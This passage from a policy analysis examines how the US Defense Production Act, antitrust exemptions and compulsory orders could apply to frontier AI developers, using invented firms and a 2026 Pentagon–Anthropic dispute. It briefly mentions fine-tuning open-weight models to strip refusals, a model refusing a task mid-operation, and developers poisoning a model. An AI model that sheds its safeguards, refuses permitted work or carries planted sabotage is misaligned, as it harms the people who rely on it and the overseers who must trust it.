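Tarn Labs, the invented developer from earlier sections, shows how much the choice matters. It rents 10,000 chips, trained a frontier model and earns $1 billion a year. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the whole cluster needs 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations:

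10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

Tarn could train for nine months and stay below a compute threshold set at that level. A capability test would almost certainly cover it, and so would a revenue threshold of $500 million. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law would not apply to Tarn at all, though it might apply to a richer rival with a worse model.

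Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, are the hardest to fit into a class. Anyone can download such a model and train it a little more, perhaps to remove its refusals, with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute. This threshold exempts the many small companies that adapt published models from being treated as providers, but also anyone who removes the safeguards with little compute.

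In practice, the rule may not reach a foreign open-weight developer. If Larch must wait 60 days for approval and a Chinese company publishes a similar model on the first day of that wait, American customers can run the Chinese model on their own servers. Congress could place legal obligations on the American cloud companies that host it. This would help with large deployments, but not with a company that runs the model on its own chips.

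### A voluntary agreement among competitors

Section 708 of the DPA lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement, a joint plan among competing companies that gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Section 708 is one of the Act's permanent sections.

The U.S. Code sets out a long procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes, and usually delegates the work to an official whose appointment the Senate has confirmed.
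2. At least ten days before talking to companies, the official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The attorney general must approve the talks in advance.
3. Rules for developing and carrying out such agreements must be in place. Officials have to publish a proposed rule for comment, and the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect.
4. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official or a delegate chairs, with the Justice Department and the FTC in the room. The official announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. The public can attend unless the subject is confidential.
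5. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.

The agreement then lasts five years, and the government can renew it. The companies carry it out through more detailed "plans of action", which need the same approval. Either the sponsoring official or the attorney general can change or end the agreement at any time, and the antitrust protection then no longer covers anything the companies do afterwards.

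The munitions industry is just starting this process. On 11 June 2026 Trump found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains might impair the production of missiles and other munitions, and delegated the section 708 powers to the defence secretary (Federal Register, 2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official who had pushed for this move for nine months, said the aim was to let suppliers work together and "essentially collude" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*, 2026). For example, he wanted to gather the 10 to 12 companies that hope to make solid rocket motors and ask them how best to approach the market.

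The determination doesn't approve any plan among the munitions companies, and there seems to be no published agreement so far. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* advises companies not to rely on section 708 to coordinate until the government has approved an agreement that involves them. The statute also protects steps taken to develop an agreement, but only if the companies follow its procedure, so two rocket makers that settled production quotas informally would have no defence.

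Nuclear fuel companies have got much further. The Energy Department issued an interim rule for section 708 agreements in August 2025. It proposed a draft agreement on 17 November and allowed a week for comments, according to Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025). The Justice Department published a notice on the agreement in the Federal Register (2025) on 19 December. Its *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement* announced approval of an updated version and its plans of action on 23 April 2026, about eight months after the rule. The companies can now coordinate on capacity from mining to reprocessing. This process would be far too slow for a government that needed chips within a month, though the president can skip the early consultations after an event that damages or destroys critical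 infrastructure.

An agreement like this could help the three invented developers share the government's order. They could tell one another how many chips were idle, agree that each would give 12.5%, and arrange for Medlar to take on some of Larch's displaced customers. Without section 708's antitrust protection, competitors that exchanged capacity figures and divided up customers would probably be treated as a cartel.

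Steptoe's *DOJ Antitrust Approval of DOE Defense Production Act Consortium Agreements* stresses that the defence falls short of absolute immunity. The company has to prove that its action was within the scope of the approved agreement and that a government official actively supervised the plan. It loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to break antitrust law. If the three developers used their meetings to fix the price of chip time for ordinary customers, section 708 wouldn't protect them. According to Mondaq, no court has published a decision on how far the defence extends.

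Customers might also sue for breach of contract. Section 708 gives the companies a defence if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency, but they must still do what they can to reduce the customer's losses. The DPA's protection for companies that comply with an order doesn't require an emergency, so Larch might prefer to receive a rated order.

Companies also don't have to join. If Sorrel stays out, Larch and Medlar have to give 15.6% of their capacity instead of 12.5%, while Sorrel trains at full speed. The participants must be reasonably representative of the industry or a segment of it, which prevents two friendly companies from passing as the whole industry but doesn't give the government a way to bring in Sorrel. Officials might have to threaten Sorrel with a rated order, which would make the agreement less voluntary.

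### An agreement to slow down

AI companies have recently sought antitrust protection for a different purpose. On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Accounts differ on how broad the request is. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as narrow, while *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

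Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a plan as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research limits damages for qualifying projects and makes courts weigh a project's benefits against its harms, but it doesn't give a complete defence.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might seem to allow competing developers to agree to slow down. Before 2009, agreements under the section had to serve preparedness programmes and the expansion of supply. Congress then replaced that wording with "to help provide for the national defense", so the text no longer rules out an agreement to make less of something. A president could argue that a model nobody can control threatens national defence, and that developers can slow down safely only if they all do so.

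The attorney general would still have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would work, and current officials don't seem inclined to make that finding. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety, and invited frontier developers to discuss specific concerns. A 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. It is a useful model for sharing warnings about attacks on AI systems, but it doesn't necessarily cover an agreement about release dates or training speed.

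Ferguson's worry has some force. Suppose Larch, Medlar and Sorrel agree that for a year nobody will train a model more capable than today's best. Larch, the current leader, would keep its position without having to compete for it, and a fourth developer might face pressure to stop just short of catching up. The limit could both improve safety and benefit Larch, so officials couldn't determine its purpose just from who benefits.

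### Sharing compute, or merging the projects

The government could also decide for itself how competitors use their chips. Under the DPA's allocation power, it might require each of the three developers to set aside 12.5% of its capacity, including Sorrel, which had refused to join a voluntary agreement. It might instead give the chips to whichever developer seemed most useful or most careful.

Several proposals go further and would concentrate the work in fewer companies. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the president uses the DPA to shut down the most advanced projects of the trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to the leader. The current Act doesn't clearly allow that, because it no longer includes a requisition power. Officials might get a similar result by allocating the trailing companies' chip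 time to the leader, but a court would have to accept a very broad reading of the allocation power.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental work. The programme would give multi-year contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and its supplies would get a DX rating, the highest priority. The companies would stay separate, but a developer outside the programme could be the last to receive chips.

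Developers could also merge by choice. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any careful project with compatible values that came close to building such a system first. This needs no government order, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and companies rarely judge their rivals that favorably.

Merging the three invented projects would give Larch's researchers 200,000 accelerators instead of 100,000. At best, this would cut a 60-day training run to 30 days, but the gain would probably be smaller because the chips would still be in different data centres. Supporters can also point out that the companies would stop using compute on nearly identical models, would have one set of weights to guard instead of three, and would not have to cut safety work to keep up with a domestic rival.

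Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues against centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power in whoever controlled the project. The Pentagon's experience in 2026 suggests a more practical objection. When Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI. If the developers were merged, it would have only one supplier, and a refusal by that supplier's staff could leave it without a model. Customers would also be unable to compare competing companies' models, which is often how they discover a model's faults.

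### What equal treatment would require

The DPA does little to ensure that a burdened company is treated fairly. Its ban on discrimination protects the government's rated orders but doesn't protect the supplier that fills them. Under another rule in the Act, small businesses should get a fair share of any material the government rations. Sorrel might use that rule to ask for chips if it were small enough to qualify, but the rule wouldn't clearly stop officials from taking most of Sorrel's chip time.

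Dividing the order among the three companies in proportion to their capacity would leave them in the same relative position, but this works only if the government can split the job. Training a single model would probably require all 25,000 chips in one place, and Larch can spare them most easily.

The government could then even out the cost with money. Suppose each hour that Larch gives up costs it $1 more than the government pays. Larch would lose $600,000 a day. If all three companies shared that cost by capacity, Larch would bear $300,000, Medlar $180,000 and Sorrel $120,000. Officials have no evident power under the DPA to make Medlar pay Larch. The companies could agree to such payments under section 708, or the government could pay the full cost, which would be simpler. Money can't fully make up for a late release, though, so on a long order the government might also move the work between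 sites.

Contract terms are harder to equalise, because the same clause can demand much more of one company than of another. Accepting "any lawful use" is no concession for a developer that never wanted a limit, but for Anthropic it meant giving up restrictions it had defended in public. The government doesn't have to give a company a contract for its principles, but it should at least offer each developer the exceptions it has given the others. OpenAI's March terms, with their limit on purchased data, would be a sensible place to start with Anthropic.

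Rivals can't ask for an exception they don't know about, so the government would also need to publish its terms. It could withhold technical details of the classified systems and still disclose the permitted uses, the limits it has accepted and what happens to a company that refuses. OpenAI has published much of this for its contract, apparently without harming the military's use of its models.

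## Deciding whether to compel a company, and with which power

Equal terms matter only after officials have decided to compel a company, and often they shouldn't compel one. Compulsion makes sense when the government needs a specific thing by a specific date, money won't get it in time, and a lawful order would. An official can check this in six steps: state the need; try to buy, where many cases should stop; choose the weakest power that would work; write the findings; set the price, duration and review; and plan how the order will end.

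### State the need

A useful statement of need gives a task, a quantity and a date, such as "600,000 accelerator-hours a day for 30 days from 1 March, to search power-station software for security holes". A goal like "American leadership in AI" isn't specific enough, because nobody could tell when an order had achieved it.

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has a serious objection to being so specific. He says Anthropic kept offering exceptions to its limits one at a time, and SecurityWeek quotes him as replying that he "can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. A commander facing a new kind of drone attack can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to approve an exception. This is a good reason to want a contract with broad terms, but a poor basis for a compulsory order, because nobody can compare "every lawful use for 20 years" with what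 another supplier offers.

Officials also contradict each other about what they need. Trump's June 2026 memo on munitions warned of production bottlenecks, but two days before its release Hegseth had rejected talk of a crisis and said that stockpiles "are great", according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war intensifies concerns*. The contradiction did little harm because the memo only opened the way to voluntary agreements among manufacturers. Civilian customers would have had good reason to complain if it had moved their orders down the queue.

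### Try to buy it

A company that doesn't bid for a defence contract may have no objection to defence work. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and interviewed some of them. The decision-makers found the Pentagon attractive as a customer despite its contract rules, which Bowne considers among the biggest obstacles. They preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly, and adjust as the work went on. Bowne recommends "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many ordinary procurement rules.

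The study predates the 2026 disputes, and what companies say they want may differ from what they would accept. Still, a department that has offered only a slow, rigid contract hasn't shown that it can't buy what it needs. It should try a better contract, a higher price and other suppliers before it considers a compulsory order.

### When the seller objects to the use

Purchase can also fail when a company has the product but won't supply it for a particular purpose. Michael argues in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write the rules, and companies comply. On this view, a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy without having been elected to do so. Michael did want guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications". He also told CBS News, in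 *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, that "You have to trust your military to do the right thing".

Amodei agrees that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and that it may choose a contractor whose views are closer to its own. He refused to supply Claude for mass domestic surveillance, which he thought was wrong, or for fully autonomous weapons, which he thought were unsafe with today's models. His refusal left the department free to use another company's model for either purpose.

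Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, thinks the Pentagon and Anthropic each have a point. He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to choose the missions of an F-35 it had sold to the military, but that a company doesn't have to sell. If the company and the Pentagon can't agree, the company loses the business and the Pentagon finds another vendor: "Neither side gets to conscript the other." To test this principle on readers who dislike the current administration, he imagines a later president who wants to drop xAI because it won't support asylum processing.

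Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide which uses are acceptable. Surveillance law dates from before AI could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covers much more than it used to. A company's refusal also gives the public little protection if a rival will sell the same thing. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) also calls for Congress to act. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests specific rules, such as barring the government from buying bulk data through brokers and requiring warrants or subpoenas for some uses of AI. These rules would limit how officials use AI without restricting its development.

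Michael's argument is strong when Congress has considered the disputed use, but much weaker otherwise. Congress has never voted, for example, on whether an AI model may assemble purchased location records into profiles of millions of Americans. An official who has to decide this week can check whether any existing statute addresses the use. If none does, the official can hardly say that elected representatives have settled the matter, and should look for a willing supplier.

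### Choose the weakest power that would work

If purchase fails, the right power depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Weakest power to try | Why not go further |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what capacity exists | A voluntary request, then the DPA's information power | An order for supply would rest on guesswork |
| Chip time by a certain date | A rated order for the missing hours | A seizure takes a whole building to get part of its output |
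| Coordination among several providers | A voluntary agreement, if there are months to spare | Rationing affects customers who have nothing to do with the problem |
| Protection against theft | Security terms in contracts, and government testing by invitation | A US critical infrastructure designation sets no security standard |
| Trust in a supplier | Ending the contract, or keeping its product out of the sensitive systems | A wider ban costs the supplier customers whose work poses no risk |
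| A model for a use its developer refuses | Another developer's model | An order to retrain the model has a weak legal basis |

People disagree about how freely a president should use the DPA. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that a law for mobilising industry in wartime has become a general tool of economic intervention that presidents of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. Authors at Cato want to cut it back. American Affairs argues the opposite, crediting the DPA with faster production of ventilators, protective equipment and vaccines during the pandemic, and with helping to resolve the baby formula shortage. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Grabow mostly objects to subsidies with no obvious end, whereas the best examples in American Affairs are shortages of a particular product at a particular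 time.

Stretching the law can also weaken political support for it. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the DPA against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, so an official who overreaches to get one model could leave every other department unable to place priority orders.

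### Write the findings before the decision

According to MeriTalk, the 17 former officials who supported Anthropic's petition for rehearing wrote that a proper supply-chain finding requires an agency to identify a specific threat, assess the possible consequences, consider alternatives and document its reasoning before it acts. The same steps suit a DPA order, with the stated need in place of the threat.

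Courts may not enforce this strictly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the Pentagon's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. But in the parallel case in California, Judge Lin treated gaps in the Pentagon's record as evidence against it. Officials cannot know in advance which kind of judge will read the file, so a careful official should aim higher than the D.C. Circuit's standard.

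The finding should also list the facts that would change the conclusion. For example, if an order for Halden's chips is based on the claim that no other provider can deliver by 1 March, the department should cancel the order when another provider can.

### Set the price, the duration and the reviewer

The price should cover what the supplier could have earned elsewhere. An official should also estimate what displaced customers will lose, because the law often does not compensate them.

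Every order needs an end date, even in wartime. Bell notes in *Defense Production Act, 1950-2020* that the original Act required annual renewal, and that Congress altered and limited its powers during the Korean War. Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose most of their value within months, so a year is too long for an AI order. A limit of 30 to 90 days is more sensible, and any extension should require a new finding.

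The reviewer should be someone who didn't negotiate with the company. One office should also keep a list of every order on each provider, so that two departments don't claim the same chips. According to War on the Rocks, the War and Navy Departments competed for supplies and contracts in the First World War until the management of production broke down. Cecire (2025) finds that recent use of the DPA has been inconsistent and unevenly coordinated, and suggests a permanent office in the executive branch to run it.

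### Plan the end before starting

An order for chip time is easy to end, since the chips go back to other customers. An order for a model is harder to end, so the department has to decide in advance who deletes the weights, what happens to software it has built around them, and which supplier takes over. A week after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran, where AI was helping to identify targets. Amodei had offered to keep the models available during a handover, which a supplier with less goodwill or less money might not have done.

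### Whether compulsion gets the government what it needs

Past emergencies suggest that compulsion works fairly well for things companies already supply. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that the Clinton and Bush administrations used the DPA to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California's utilities during an energy crisis. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, the government used it to prioritize food, bottled water and repairs to Puerto Rico's electrical systems. Chip time is much like electricity, because the provider only has to send it to a different customer. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) finds that the DPA has filled gaps in emergencies but has had mixed results in making lasting improvements to the defence industry.

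Work that depends on researchers' ideas is different, because the researchers can leave. The Cairo Review warns of this, but it argues from incentives and gives no data on how many would go. In 2018 a staff revolt led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI project. The company later resumed working with the military, apparently without being ordered to. The episode shows that employees can stop defence work for a while, but Google's work on Maven was voluntary, so it doesn't show what they would do under a legal order.

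Compulsion might also deter companies from working with the government. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential to national security* predicts that other developers will conclude they should never work with the military, since Anthropic was exposed to the threat only because it had offered its models for defence work. But Michael said that three other large developers, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all accepted the Pentagon's terms. Smaller companies with plenty of commercial customers could more easily stay away, and nobody would notice that they had decided not to bid.

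Investors also have reason to worry, because a developer has only a few months to earn back the cost of a model. If Tarn Labs expects six good months from its next model and a government order delays the release by two, Tarn could lose a third of its selling time. In the Cato Institute news release *Expert Available* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston warns that other countries might copy the tactic and threaten to blacklist American developers that don't meet their demands.

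A government can therefore probably get chip time by ordering a company to provide it, but an order for new research probably won't work, or at least not for long.

### Whether it makes models safer

Government involvement could make models harder to steal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined state without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private project among allied countries and predicts that it would have better security and higher safety standards than private companies do.

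In 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic. The former officials argued that no developer can keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. The best counterargument is the D.C. Circuit's concern that a model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

Forced retraining would be the riskiest demand, and officials have no earlier DPA case to learn from. Michael himself worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military. If he is right, ordering an unwilling developer's engineers to retrain the model makes little sense as a remedy, because it gives them both the opportunity and a motive to poison it.

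Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Her proposed safeguards include a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block major decisions, fixed risk levels at which development stops, and a way for staff to dissent anonymously and have their complaints resolved. An official who compels work on a model could easily adopt the last two.

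Safety therefore depends much more on what the government demands than on whether it compels the company. Help with security, or an order to fix a known weakness, could make a model safer. An order to remove safeguards seems unlikely to do so, unless the department could show that a particular refusal endangers people.

### Whose power it checks

Supporters of public control point out that a few companies already hold a great deal of power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the cost of chips and data has created an oligopoly, in which better models attract more users, who generate more data for the next models. Schneier and Sanders want to turn failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. On this view, a public laboratory could answer to voters instead of a company's investors.

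The allied proposal concedes that its project would concentrate power further, reducing frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and would be more bureaucratic than the market. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* considers these drawbacks too great, because people find out which ideas work through competition among companies. It prefers broad-based taxes or general regulation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests a middle course, in which public, private and open-source models compete, and an independent oversight body has the power to demand evidence.

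The disagreement is partly about which failure is easier to correct. Customers can leave a private developer that abuses its position, and Congress can regulate it. If officials abuse their control of the only frontier project, customers have no alternative, and the people who would have to stop the abuse may work for the same government. Elections do provide a check, but they work slowly on a classified programme.

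A compulsory order moves a decision from a company's executives to an official. It doesn't make the company accountable to voters, and it checks corporate power only if someone else can check the official. At present, courts defer heavily to the government on national security, orders often come from officials who are also negotiating with the company, and Congress has set few rules for military AI. Under those conditions, broad orders increase the state's power more than the public's. A narrow, published order for a month of chip time hardly changes the balance between the two.

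### Warning signs

Four things should make an official, a company's lawyer or a judge suspicious of an order:

- **No stated need.** The order praises the product's importance but doesn't name a task, a quantity or a date.
- **Findings written after the decision.** Hegseth signed the formal determinations against Anthropic four days after announcing the result.
- **Open-ended terms.** The order lasts "until further notice", or covers any use the government may think of later.
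- **One company singled out after criticism.** Similar companies didn't get the same demand, and this one had recently annoyed the government.

None of these proves that an order is unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion despite its timing. Each can have an innocent explanation, but the official should have to give it. An emergency may leave no time for paperwork, for example, and sometimes only one company has what the government needs.

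### An order that passes

Suppose that in spring 2027, with the DPA still in force, an attacker damages control software at power stations in nine states. The homeland security department needs 600,000 accelerator-hours a day for 30 days to check the remaining stations' software with Tarn's model. Tarn is willing to supply the model on its usual terms, so the department lacks only the chips to run it.

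The department asks six cloud companies. Only Halden Compute can host the whole job securely within a week, and it has 240,000 idle hours a day. The department then offers Halden's customers $4 for each hour they postpone, twice what they paid. They release 150,000 hours a day, which leaves a gap:

600,000 − 240,000 − 150,000 = 210,000

The department writes its finding on Tuesday and on Wednesday sends Halden a rated order compelling it to take only those 210,000 hours from other customers. Those customers lose about a tenth of their remaining hours, rather than the sixth they would have lost if the department hadn't bought any back. Buying back the other 150,000 hours costs an extra $9 million over the month (150,000 × $2 × 30). The department might have got the rest by offering $10, so it records that it stopped at $4 because the customers who hadn't replied were in the middle of training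 runs or medical work, and there was no time for another round of offers.

An official who took no part in the talks reviews the order on day 15, and it expires on day 30. Halden's chief executive had criticised the government's energy policy a month earlier, but that doesn't make the order suspicious, because the department asked five other companies directly for the same thing and its file shows why they couldn't provide it.

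### An order that fails

Now suppose Tarn's chief executive tells a Senate committee that a domestic monitoring programme is dangerous. The next morning an official posts online that Tarn will supply its model "on the nation's terms". Six days later the department signs a finding that Tarn's model is vital to national defence, and orders Tarn to provide a version without trained-in safeguards until further notice. Two rivals sell equally good models to the department, and neither receives an order.

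All four warning signs are present, but the department may still have a real task for the company, such as translating a backlog of intercepted documents. Even then, Tarn would need weeks to retrain its model, and would probably spend some of them in court, while either rival could start translating tomorrow under its existing contract.
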